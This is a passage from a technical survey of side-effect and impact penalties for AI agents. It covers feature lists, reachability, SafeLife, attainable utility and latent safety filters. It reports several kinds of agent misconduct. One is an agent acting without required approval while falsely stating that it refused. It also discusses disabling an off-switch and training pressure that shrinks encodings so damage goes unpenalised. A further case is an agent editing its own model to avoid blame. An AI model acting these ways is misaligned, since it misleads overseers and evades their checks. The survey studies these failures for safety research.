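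The choice of which variables to look for can by itself decide the verdict. Suppose a tester finds counterparts of A, J and L in a network trained on server logs, but none of JD. Under the 2015 version of the HP definition, the agent's and the job's commands are then a joint cause of the loss in the learned model, as they were in the coarse model. If the logs record that the job found nothing to delete, the network may still contain JD in a form that the tester's map could not capture. If the tester found it, the job's command would no longer count as part of the cause.

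## Measuring impact in variables chosen by people

Someone who searches a trained network for V, the variable for whether the vase is whole, already knows what V stands for. A designer can skip the search by writing the variables down and computing an impact penalty from them. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, express such a penalty with features. A feature is a function that assigns a number to each state of the world, such as a room's temperature, or 1 for an unbroken vase and 0 for a broken one. If Φ(s) is the list of all the features' values in state s, the penalty is

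D(Φ(s_t), Φ(s′_t)),

where s_t is the actual state, s′_t is the baseline and D is a distance between the two lists. Whichever distance the designer picks, two states with the same feature values are zero apart, so a change that alters no feature costs the agent nothing.

### Billions of coarse features

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that would make simple goals safe even for a very powerful AI, which might otherwise pursue "make paperclips" by taking over the Earth's resources. Their baseline is the world in which the AI is never switched on. They imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so both outcomes are possible. X is the event that the signal gets through.

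They propose describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these variables, with continuous ones sorted into bins. One version of the penalty is

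R = max_v |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|,

where v ranges over every combination of values. Nobody has to care about Io. The variables are there because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them, and each one added should make a loophole harder to find. They don't need careful definitions either. The stock exchange's numbers can be whatever signal arrives on a certain wire.

The features must not be too fine, because a description of every atom would make every possible world different from every other. Since the AI is running in one set of possible worlds and off in the other, the two sets would have nothing in common, whatever the AI did. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that coarser features only partly solve this. In a chaotic system, a small disturbance can grow until it changes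 the weather, which even a coarse description includes. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on probabilities here, since an AI that can't predict how its actions will affect the weather should assign nearly the same chance of rain with and without those actions.

Features can also be too coarse. Total waste, like total cholesterol, combines things with different effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces ten tonnes of oxygen and another produces two tonnes of poison, for the same output. The AI would prefer the second reaction because its waste weighs less. A smaller penalty wouldn't change that preference, and a large enough one would make the AI shut the plant down.

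Restricting the list to large physical objects doesn't help. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI that finds it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. They conclude that a designer has to specify which changes matter to people, although impact measures were appealing partly because they would avoid this work.

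Adding variables can even weaken the penalty. Suppose one feature records whether people control the power grid, and they keep control only if the AI is off. With this feature alone, R is 1. Adding 20 features that behave like independent coin tosses, whether or not the AI is on, gives every combination of values a probability of at most 1 in 2²⁰, so R falls to about one in a million. If R were half the sum of the differences in probability instead of the largest difference, it would still be 1. In Naiff and Goel's version of the measure, adding variables can instead inflate the penalty. Their version takes the expected value of the largest difference in any single feature between the actual state and the baseline. If the tosses in the two states are independent, at least one almost always differs, so the penalty is close to 1 even for a harmless action.

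Armstrong and Levinstein have to exclude the AI's own electricity consumption from the list of variables because it would immediately reveal that the AI was on. They allow the consumption of a whole county if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. The designer thus decides beforehand that some of the AI's effects don't count.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues hoped to avoid a list of features that takes so much human input. Their measure, relative reachability, asks what the agent has made impossible:

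d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

S is the set of all states. In the simplest version, and in a world without chance, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can eventually get from s to x and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the proportion of all states that the agent could reach from the baseline but can no longer reach.

Their worked example has two vases and an agent that is supposed to do nothing. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. All four are within reach at the start. Once the agent breaks the first vase, it can never return to "both whole" or get to "only the second broken", so the penalty is 2/4. Merging states changes the result:

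| States the model distinguishes | Breaking vase 1 | Breaking vase 2 | Breaking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| none, one or two broken | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| none broken, something broken | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| vase 2 whole, vase 2 broken | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The second row merges the two states with one broken vase, which lowers the penalty for the first breakage. In the third row, an agent that has broken one vase can break the other with no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to avoid this fault, which they had found in a simpler measure that gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the last row, vase 1 has no variable, so the agent can break it without penalty.

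Other merges leave the penalty undefined. If "both whole" and "only the first broken" become one state while the remaining two stay separate, breaking the second vase can lead from the merged state to either of the other two, depending on whether the first vase was already broken.

The average also includes states that nobody could have reached. Suppose the description has variables for ten other vases that were already broken. Each doubles the number of states, but breaking vase 1 makes no more of them unreachable than before, so the penalty for breaking it drops from 1/2 to 1/2048. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states by how much people value them, perhaps learning the weights from human feedback. For worlds with too many states to visit exactly, they also propose giving partial credit for reaching a similar state. Somebody must then choose the measure of similarity. If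 it ignores colour, an agent that can replace a blue vase with a red one gets no penalty for breaking the blue one.

### SafeLife and the cells that count

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced an early benchmark for side effects on a grid that follows Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for removing red patterns or for building new ones on blue squares. Green patterns near these targets don't affect its reward, but they are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new cells at random, and the resulting yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance.

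Wainwright and Eckersley used an inaction baseline. Because the patterns may still be changing, they ran both the agent's grid and the baseline grid for another 1,000 steps and recorded how often each square held a live cell of each colour. Their distance is the smallest total change that turns one set of frequencies into the other, where moving a live cell by n squares counts as tanh(n/5) (0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five) and removing it counts as 1. A pattern that has shifted slightly therefore counts as almost unharmed. Changing which cells are alive at the same time doesn't affect the distance, as long as each is alive equally often.

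The official safety score includes only the green cells. Agents trained without a penalty achieved 76% of the possible performance at removing static patterns and did 27% of the possible damage to green cells. For building patterns, performance was 48% and damage was 35%. The researchers also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. At a moderate weight, this penalty reduced damage to 19% for removing patterns and 21% for building them, and reduced performance to 70% and 42%, respectively.

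In removal levels with spawners, a lighter version of this penalty lowered the damage to green cells from 28% to 23%. But it raised the disturbance of yellow cells from 9%, about what chance alone would produce, to 91%, because it rewarded agents for destroying new cells as they appeared. Someone who measured only the green cells might conclude that the penalty had made the agents slightly safer.

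### A robot whose model has no rug

In SafeLife, the agent could at least see the green cells. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies a robot that must push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The robot's model describes each state by ⟨x, y, b⟩, where x and y are the robot's position and b is whether it is pushing the box. The room also has a rug that the box dirties, but the model has no variable for the rug.

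A small version shows how much the penalty depends on which features are listed. The robot and a muddy box start in the first column of the middle row of a grid with five columns and three rows, and they have to reach the last column of that row. A rug covers the three squares between the start and the goal. The straight route crosses the rug and takes four moves, while a detour along the top row avoids it and takes six. The box leaves mud on every square it enters. The penalty is the number of features whose final values differ from those in a baseline where the robot stays at the start.

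| Features | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| x, y, b | 1 | 1 |
| x, y, b and whether the rug is clean | 2 | 1 |
| x, y, b and whether each of the 15 squares is clean | 5 | 7 |

The robot's x differs from the baseline on either route, which adds 1 to every score. With the first list, the penalty doesn't affect the choice, and the robot takes the shorter route over the rug. With the second, it takes the detour if each point of penalty counts for more than two moves. With the third, it goes over the rug however large the penalty is, because mud on the rug counts the same as mud on bare floor, and the detour covers more floor. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's experiments, dirtying the rug counts as much as five moves. The straight route would then count as at least nine moves and the detour as six, so only the second list can lead to the better choice.

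People could correct the robot when it dirties the rug, but Saisubramanian and Zilberstein warn that its state may not contain enough information for it to learn from the corrections. If someone takes the rug away for cleaning, the same ⟨x, y, b⟩ that was harmful becomes harmless. The researchers therefore change the room rather than the robot's model. A person who can see the rug watches a few of the robot's routes and then moves, covers or removes the rug. In simulations with 24 possible changes, five sample routes were enough to find a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's behaviour.

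Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as harmful. A robot may detect the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people object to scratches.

Researchers have looked for ways to detect missing features. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot estimates how well its existing features explain what a person is trying to teach it. If its confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. This depends on someone objecting, and people may not object if the robot behaves well despite the missing feature. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that satisfies its user because it seems to keep its coffee away from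 both a laptop and a phone, although its representation includes only the laptop. When the phone is there without the laptop, the robot no longer avoids it, and the user has to complain before the robot extends the feature to all electronic devices.

### What benchmarks for language-model agents check

Much of a software system's state is already in a database, so a benchmark can compare the whole database before and after a run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) does this for simulated customer-service and IT systems. A program matches the rows of the two versions, ignores columns that vary between runs anyway, such as timestamps, and checks the remaining differences against a description of damage written for each task. In one task, the agent must wait for a board to approve a change. Every model family tested went ahead without approval in at least one run. One family did so even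 though its output stated that it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have scored it as safe.

Someone still has to interpret the differences this method finds. Khurdi notes that resetting the altered column afterwards would not supply the authorisation that the agent never obtained. For the same reason, comparing only the first and last states can miss harm from a change that the agent made and then reversed.

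*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) looks at actions as well as end states. Its benchmark has 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the designers list which writes (actions that change something) the user has authorised, and any other successful write counts as collateral damage. Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs included collateral damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Counting only writes visible to outsiders halves the overall rate to 7.6%.

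The benchmark records each write as a tool, an action, an object, the set of fields changed and whether the effect reaches outsiders. Whether a write is authorised does not depend on the new contents of a field, so an insulting reply to the right customer would not count as collateral damage. The program also excludes actions that only read data. It does not weight writes by severity, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts as much as a cancelled series of meetings.

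What researchers choose to count can decide whether a safeguard seems to work. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small language models tasks on nine kinds of database. They marked every fiftieth record as protected and measured how often protected records were permanently lost, after any recovery the database offers by default. An agent that deleted ten records at random would have only an 18% chance of deleting at least one protected record.

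On this measure, restricting the agents' permissions reduced losses on six of the eight kinds of database where Kaya and colleagues could test it. But in more than half of the runs with losses, the agents had deleted only a backup copy of the orders table. When the researchers counted only original records, the restrictions made almost no difference on four of the eight, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. The value of protecting a backup copy depends on whether anyone will need it, and comparing records can't show that.

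Some harms don't appear in any single variable. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on hazards such as allergies and medication interactions. Each fact the agent sees is harmless alone, and the danger appears only when two are combined, so an audit that checked each record separately would find nothing wrong. The benchmark can score the outcome from logs because its designers knew which two facts to connect.

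The alternative to a list is to ask a judge to assess the impact. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies how agents repair damage, and its rubric scores their collateral impact from 1, for severe unnecessary damage, to 5, if "nothing valuable or necessary was broken". A judge can penalise a loss that no designer anticipated. But judges may disagree about what was valuable, and a judge who relies on the agent's own account would be fooled by the models that reported a refusal in Khurdi's tests.

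## Measuring impact in variables the agent has learned

A designer who writes down the features by hand has to think of the rug before the robot drags mud across it, and nobody can think of everything in a house that the robot should leave alone. Some damage is also hard to define, even though people recognise it at once. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot lifting an open bag of sweets by the bottom. A camera image shows whether the sweets have spilled, but it is hard to write a formula for a spill in terms of positions and speeds. Training produces variables that nobody has to list, so some designers use those to measure impact or the risk of harm.

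### Goals in place of features

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue goals other than its task. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) argue that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it, even if they never wrote that goal down.

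The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward under R_i, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. The division makes the penalty less sensitive to the units of the auxiliary rewards. Like the penalty on features, the numerator is a distance between two lists of numbers, but each number is now the value of a goal. The penalty therefore depends on the choice of goals, as the earlier one depended on the choice of variables.

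For example, let R₁ give a reward of 1 for each step at which the vase is whole, and let R₂ give a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends at a window two steps away. Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

| Action | Q₁ (vase whole) | Q₂ (robot at the window) |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 10 | 8.1 |
| step towards the window | 10 | 9 |
| break the vase | 0 | 8.1 |

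With R₁ as the only auxiliary goal, breaking the vase has a penalty of 10/10 = 1 (before multiplying by λ) and the step has none. With only R₂, the step has a penalty of 0.9/8.1 = 0.11 and breaking the vase has none. But if the shards blocked the way to the window, breaking the vase would also lower Q₂ and so be penalized. An auxiliary goal can therefore lead to a penalty for damaging something that isn't in its reward, which a list of features can't do.

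The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If an agent is about to be shut down, disabling its off-switch leaves it better able to pursue almost any goal than doing nothing would, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state.

In five small grid worlds, an AUP agent that could simulate nine steps ahead achieved the best possible outcome every time, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. Five random goals were enough in a world where the danger was pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. A version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test because it could still have disabled the switch one step later, so disabling it now hardly changed what it could achieve.

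One objection is that AUP measures only the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel report an argument by Stuart Armstrong that an agent could get around a limit on its power by building a second agent that isn't subject to the limit. Lindner and colleagues add that somebody still has to specify the auxiliary goals well enough to reflect which effects matter.

### An auxiliary goal from a learned encoder

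Random goals defined on raw states are too hard to learn in a world with billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead took a goal from a learned encoder and tested it in SafeLife, the grid game with fragile green cells. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder then learned to compress each of the resulting screens to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could collect after each action. With that network fixed, the agent then trained on its task with the AUP penalty, usually for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

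The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Damage to green cells, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| building patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| building patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |

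The reductions are notable because nothing in the set-up referred to green cells, but it is less clear how much the learned variable contributed. A random projection, which turns the screen into one number without training, reduced damage by 48% on the task with spawners, compared with 61% for the encoder. It had little effect on the other tasks, and none on the task of removing patterns. A simple penalty for departing from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP in two tasks without spawners, but it earned less reward, and with spawners it usually earned none.

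Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which was puzzling because the small grid worlds had shown the reverse. Encoders with more latent variables also tended to do worse, perhaps because their goals were harder to learn. The main tests used the same levels as training, in sets of eight, and the results depended on the set. In further runs where every episode had a new level, the AUP agent still caused less damage than an agent with no penalty. At high values of λ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

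In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) still compare actions with a cautious default action, but they replace the Q-values with arbitrary scores, such as ratings by smaller models. The choice of scores then plays the role that the auxiliary goals played.

### What a change of encoding can do

A designer could also measure impact without goals, as the distance between the codes that an encoder assigns to states. This distance depends on the encoding, even when the encoding loses no information. Let p be the robot's position in metres and V, as before, be 1 while the vase is whole. For each encoding, the table gives the sum of the absolute changes in the code when the robot moves forward one metre, when the vase breaks, and when both happen together.

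| Code | Robot's step | Vase breaks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and V | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p and V/100 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| p + V and V/100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| p alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three codes are invertible, meaning that p and V can be recovered from each of them, so different states always have different codes. Any distance that is zero only between identical codes therefore penalizes the broken vase, but the penalty can be arbitrarily small. The third code also combines p and V in one variable, p + V. Breaking the vase lowers this variable by 1, which cancels the robot's step, so stepping forward and breaking the vase has a smaller penalty than stepping forward alone.

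Shrinking an effect can change what the agent does. Suppose the robot can go straight through the vase in three metres or around it in three and a half, and the designer uses the stepwise inaction baseline. With the first code, the straight route has a total penalty of 4 and the detour 3.5, so a large enough weight makes the robot go around. With the second code, the totals are 3.01 and 3.5. The straight route is now faster and has the lower penalty, so raising the weight only makes the robot prefer it more strongly.

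A designer who knows which variable represents the vase can multiply it by 100. Otherwise, the designer can divide every variable by its standard deviation in the training data, which removes the arbitrary units. If the vase is broken in one image in 10,000, that standard deviation is about 0.01 for V and 0.0001 for V/100, so breaking the vase counts as a change of about 100 with either variable. But a rare and harmless change, such as a picture hanging crooked, could count just as much. Dividing by the standard deviation also doesn't undo non-linear distortions, which can move some states closer together and others further apart.

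Such changes don't affect AUP if its auxiliary goals are defined on states of the world, because relabelling the states doesn't alter what the agent can achieve. They can affect it if the goals are defined on the encoder's code. In the example with the vase and the window, the penalty for breaking the vase is 10/18.1 = 0.55 when both goals count. If the encoder supplies V/100 as the first reward, breaking the vase lowers Q₁ from 0.1 to 0, and the penalty is only 0.1/8.2 = 0.012. The division in AUP's formula would cancel the rescaling if it applied equally to all the goals, but here it applies to only one.

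The distance between two codes can also be a poor guide to whether the agent can undo a change. A broken vase may look much like a whole one and so have a similar code, even though no action can restore it. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes the same problem in planning, where unreachable states can look promising because they are close in the latent space.

The fourth code, p alone, is lossy because it is the same for a whole vase and a broken one. No weight or distance can make the breakage count, just as when a feature is missing from a designer's list. A usable measure has to ignore some details, so how well it works depends on which differences the encoder drops.

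*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example of how bad the loss can be. The state has two parts, and the code contains only the first. The second part never influences the first, but it makes the system less safe as it grows, and it grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. The system stays safe if the second part starts at zero and becomes arbitrarily unsafe if it starts slightly above zero, yet the codes and the agent's actions are the same at every moment in both cases. No monitor that reads only codes and actions can therefore detect the danger. Checking the model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model predicts the codes perfectly.

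If safety can differ only by a limited amount between states with the same code, a designer can add a safety margin to allow for the information lost in encoding. By the same reasoning, an impact penalty could include a margin equal to the worst harm that could be missing from the code. But calculating that margin requires access to the true states, or at least a good idea of what the encoder has dropped.

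### Tests in learned latent spaces

Much of the recent experimental evidence comes from latent safety filters. These filters use a world model's codes to check each proposed action, and replace any that they predict will lead to failure. The results bear on impact penalties only indirectly, because the filters check for failures that people have labelled, whereas an impact penalty measures any departure from a baseline. But both methods can respond only to differences that the codes retain.

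Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise failures from encoded camera images. In a simulation where a robot had to handle objects without toppling them, their filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered robot. They note that even a perfect solution would only give assurance about the robot's "representation of the world".

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when a world model's representation lacks something important. A robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the safety filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials. With an infrared camera as well, it prevented overheating in all 20. A linear probe on the codes for the colour images classified the wax as safe or overheated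 with 87% accuracy, but most of the data showed safe wax. The average of the probe's accuracies on safe and overheated wax was only 63%.

A colour image reveals little about temperature, so a better encoder could help only to a limited extent. In an experiment from November 2026, however, the encoder lost information that was clearly visible in the images. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, had a planner steer a ball through a simulated maze with one block in its way. They created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. They compared three encoders, all of which received images showing the block. The distances below are medians, relative to the typical distance between scenes from different pairs.

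| Encoder | Distance within a pair | Pairs the filter separated | Dangerous pushes accepted, block only | Safe pushes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| world model trained without safety labels | 0.000012 | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| world model trained partly on safety labels | 0.011 | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 0.88 | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Moving the block therefore barely changed the first code. The change wasn't exactly zero, so the code may not be strictly lossy for these scenes, but the trained filter couldn't use a change that small. In practice, an invertible encoding is as bad as a lossy one if it shrinks an effect below the errors of the networks that take it as input.

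The researchers set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all dangerous pushes, and all three filters met this target. An overall error rate can therefore look fine even when the errors are concentrated on an object that the code barely represents. The experiment used one environment and one world model, and the first two encoders were each trained once. The third encoder did well because its labels said which pushes ended in collisions. Such labels help with known dangers, but impact measures are also meant to catch damage that nobody has thought to label.

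### Human and learned variables compared

The evidence does not establish whether learned variables or variables listed by a person capture more kinds of damage. Learned variables made it possible to detect toppled objects without a formula, but the camera-based filter missed overheating wax, and the first world model almost left out the block. A person listing variables may also forget something, such as the rug. The SafeLife experiment comes closest to showing that a learned variable can protect things nobody listed, although the random projection's success on one task weakens this evidence. No experiment described here compares the two approaches on the same unanticipated damage, so the claim that learned variables capture more still rests mainly on argument.

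Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *AnySafe* that raw distances between codes disagree with human judgement. Users specified a failure with an image, and a filter avoided states whose codes were similar to the image's. In a simulated driving task, the researchers trained a further network, a projector, to make similarity between codes match the actual distance between the car's positions. This raised the filter's balanced accuracy at identifying unsafe states from 75.5% to 94.2%, and the share of runs that stayed safe from 83.6% to 92.4%.

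The filter still needed the original code. With projected codes alone, only 50.4% of runs stayed safe, because the projection had dropped the car's heading. A code can therefore match people's idea of similarity and still lack information a robot needs to avoid a crash. Variables that people define can also conflict with their judgement, as when a chemical plant's waste is measured by total mass, but people can see the mistake in the definition.

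The main legibility advantage of human-chosen variables is that people can tell when one has not been measured. Kim and colleagues explain that when a designer has specified the state, an unmeasured temperature is a "known unknown", because the variable exists and its value can be estimated. A learned code may have no variable for temperature and give no sign that it is missing. People can test for a particular omission, as Mootz and colleagues did by moving the block and checking the code, but someone first has to think of the block. This kind of check therefore requires people to list some of the relevant variables themselves, which learned variables were supposed to make unnecessary.

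Unlike human definitions, learned ones may also change while the agent trains, though this concern rests largely on argument. Lindner and colleagues point out that an advanced agent may benefit from changing its own features, leaving designers unable to control how fine they are. Naiff and Goel warn that as an agent's world model improves, its measure of impact may drift away from what people consider a large impact, and they found little research on this in 2023. The maze experiment provides some indirect evidence, since adding safety labels to the world model's training made the same movement of the block about 900 times larger in relative terms. However, this compares two finished encoders and doesn't show how much one encoder drifts during training.

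Designers can prevent drift by fixing the encoder before they train the agent, as Turner and colleagues did in SafeLife. But a fixed encoder can't learn to represent anything new, and *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a pretrained world model can hallucinate in situations its training data barely covered. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact, without changing the world model. If the encoder keeps training alongside the agent, the agent's reward may also influence which differences the encoding preserves.

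## When a representation leaves out the agent's own effects

A representation could leave out an agent's effects in three ways. It could happen by accident, because the training data never show what the agent's actions change. It could happen by selection, because the reward that trains the encoder is higher when those effects look small. Or it could happen by choice, if an agent can revise its own model and prefers a version in which it doesn't count as the cause. Researchers have measured accidental omission in trained models, but they have found only a close analogue of selection and have studied choice only through formal analysis.

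### Accident: data that don't separate the action from its surroundings

A robot that always responds to a vase in the same way gives its world model little evidence about what would happen if it did nothing. If it has always driven straight through, the model may predict a broken vase even when the robot stops. The inaction baseline then already includes the damage, so the penalty is zero and, in the model, the robot's action is not a but-for cause of the breakage. Adding variables through a conservative extension wouldn't help, because the extension would keep the mistaken equation.

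Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe what such a model learns. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a leads from state s to s′, and let π(a | s) be how often the recorded agent takes a in s. A model that ignores the action can still fit the average

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s).

When the agent always acts the same way, this average equals the true probability given that action, so ignoring the action causes no errors on the training data.

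Nam and colleagues looked for this in world models trained on expert recordings. They held a state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's output changed. The output changed less where the experts' goal tightly constrained their actions, such as when they approached a block to push it. They point out that low sensitivity doesn't prove a prediction is wrong. But a model trained on pushing the block also did badly when the task was to avoid it, even though avoiding it took only familiar movements.

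Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure the error directly. They change an action slightly and compare the true change in the outcome, Δ, with the predicted change, Δ̂:

AP = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖.

A model that ignores actions always has Δ̂ = 0 and therefore scores 1, however well it predicts ordinary behaviour. Gaggar and colleagues retrained a world model's next-state predictor on 100,000 interactions of different kinds. Training on successful demonstrations produced accurate predictions of states but poorer predictions of what a changed action would do. Adding random noise to the demonstrated actions left the error on states about the same but improved predictions of the effects of actions by about 16% for pushing a cube and 48% for inserting a peg. Both tasks were simulated, and the measure needs a simulator because it restarts the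 world from exactly the same state.

*Learning What Actions Change* (2026) avoids the restarts. It adds noise to a robot's actions and trains a video model so that the noise changes its videos the way it changes the recordings. On one set of real robot data, the correlation between success rates in the model and on the robot rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

The training method can also cause a representation to leave out the agent's effects. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) points out that in a common way of training joint-embedding models, the network that produces the target is given a recording that already contains the action's effect. The predictor can then match the target without using its action input.

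### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model, which predicts the next item in a series of actions and observations, can make a different mistake. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The opened box always holds the prize in these recordings, so P(prize | a) = 1 for either choice a.

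Now the model chooses the box. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks at random, and then predicts the prize with certainty. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize's location, but the model's own choice isn't. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, written do(a), which leaves the probabilities of the two locations θ unchanged:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = ½.

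An error of this kind could hide damage. Suppose half the folders on a server are obsolete, and an administrator who knows which ones deletes only those. The logs contain no deletion that anyone complained about, so a model trained on them will predict that its own deletions are harmless, even though half the folders it might pick contain files that somebody needs. The error can also count against the agent, so it has no systematic bias in the agent's favour. If the administrator restarts a machine only when it is about to crash, the model may predict a crash after its own restarts.

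More recordings of the expert don't help, because the model already fits them perfectly. Ortega and colleagues stress that computing the effect of an intervention requires the causal structure. If opening a box put the prize inside it, the recordings would look the same, but the model's confident prediction would be right.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes these delusions, and reports fewer of them after retraining in experiments with simple games. Unlike a training method that Ortega and colleagues proposed, retraining doesn't need an expert who can see the hidden information. On the server, though, the model would have to delete some folders that people need before the data contained any complaints.

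### Selection: when a smaller encoding pays

The penalty affects which plan an agent selects, but not whether accidents happen. Suppose a robot earns 10 for going straight through a vase and 8 for a detour, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 5. Going straight then scores only 5, so the robot takes the detour. The penalty is proportional to how much the encoding changes when the vase breaks, so multiplying the vase's feature by a scale k also multiplies the penalty by k.

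| Scale k | Through the vase | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 8 |

If the total reward also trains the encoder, this can happen without any plan on the agent's part. Let p be the probability that the robot goes through the vase. Its expected reward is

8 + 2p − 5kp.

Lowering k raises this number whenever p is above 0, but lowering p raises it only while k is above 0.4. The result depends on which of the two changes faster. If the robot quickly learns to take the detour, it stops breaking vases, and lowering k no longer raises the number. But learning agents usually keep trying other actions occasionally. If this one breaks a vase in 5% of its attempts, k keeps falling unless something else holds it in place. Once k is below 0.4, the robot does best by breaking the vase every time.

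Requiring an invertible encoding wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a feature can shrink without losing any information.

None of the experiments described here trained an encoder on an impact penalty to see whether the encoding shrinks. The closest evidence comes from encoders trained only to make their own codes predictable, which can collapse. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained one on images of a single dot, and it gave every position of the dot the same code. In harder tasks the collapse was partial. When an agent had to push a block, a linear probe recovered the block's position with an R² of 0.35 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.95 when a further training term prevented collapse.

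In that training, minimising a distance between codes was enough to destroy information, even without a reward. An impact penalty is often also a distance between codes, so it is reasonable to expect a similar pressure to discard information, although other parts of the training objective may oppose it. It is unknown how strong this pressure would be in a realistic agent.

### Choice: an agent that can revise its model

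Research on low impact has often set this possibility aside. Naiff and Goel, for example, assume in a footnote that the agent does not tamper with its own world model to cheat itself, and they compare the problem to reward tampering.

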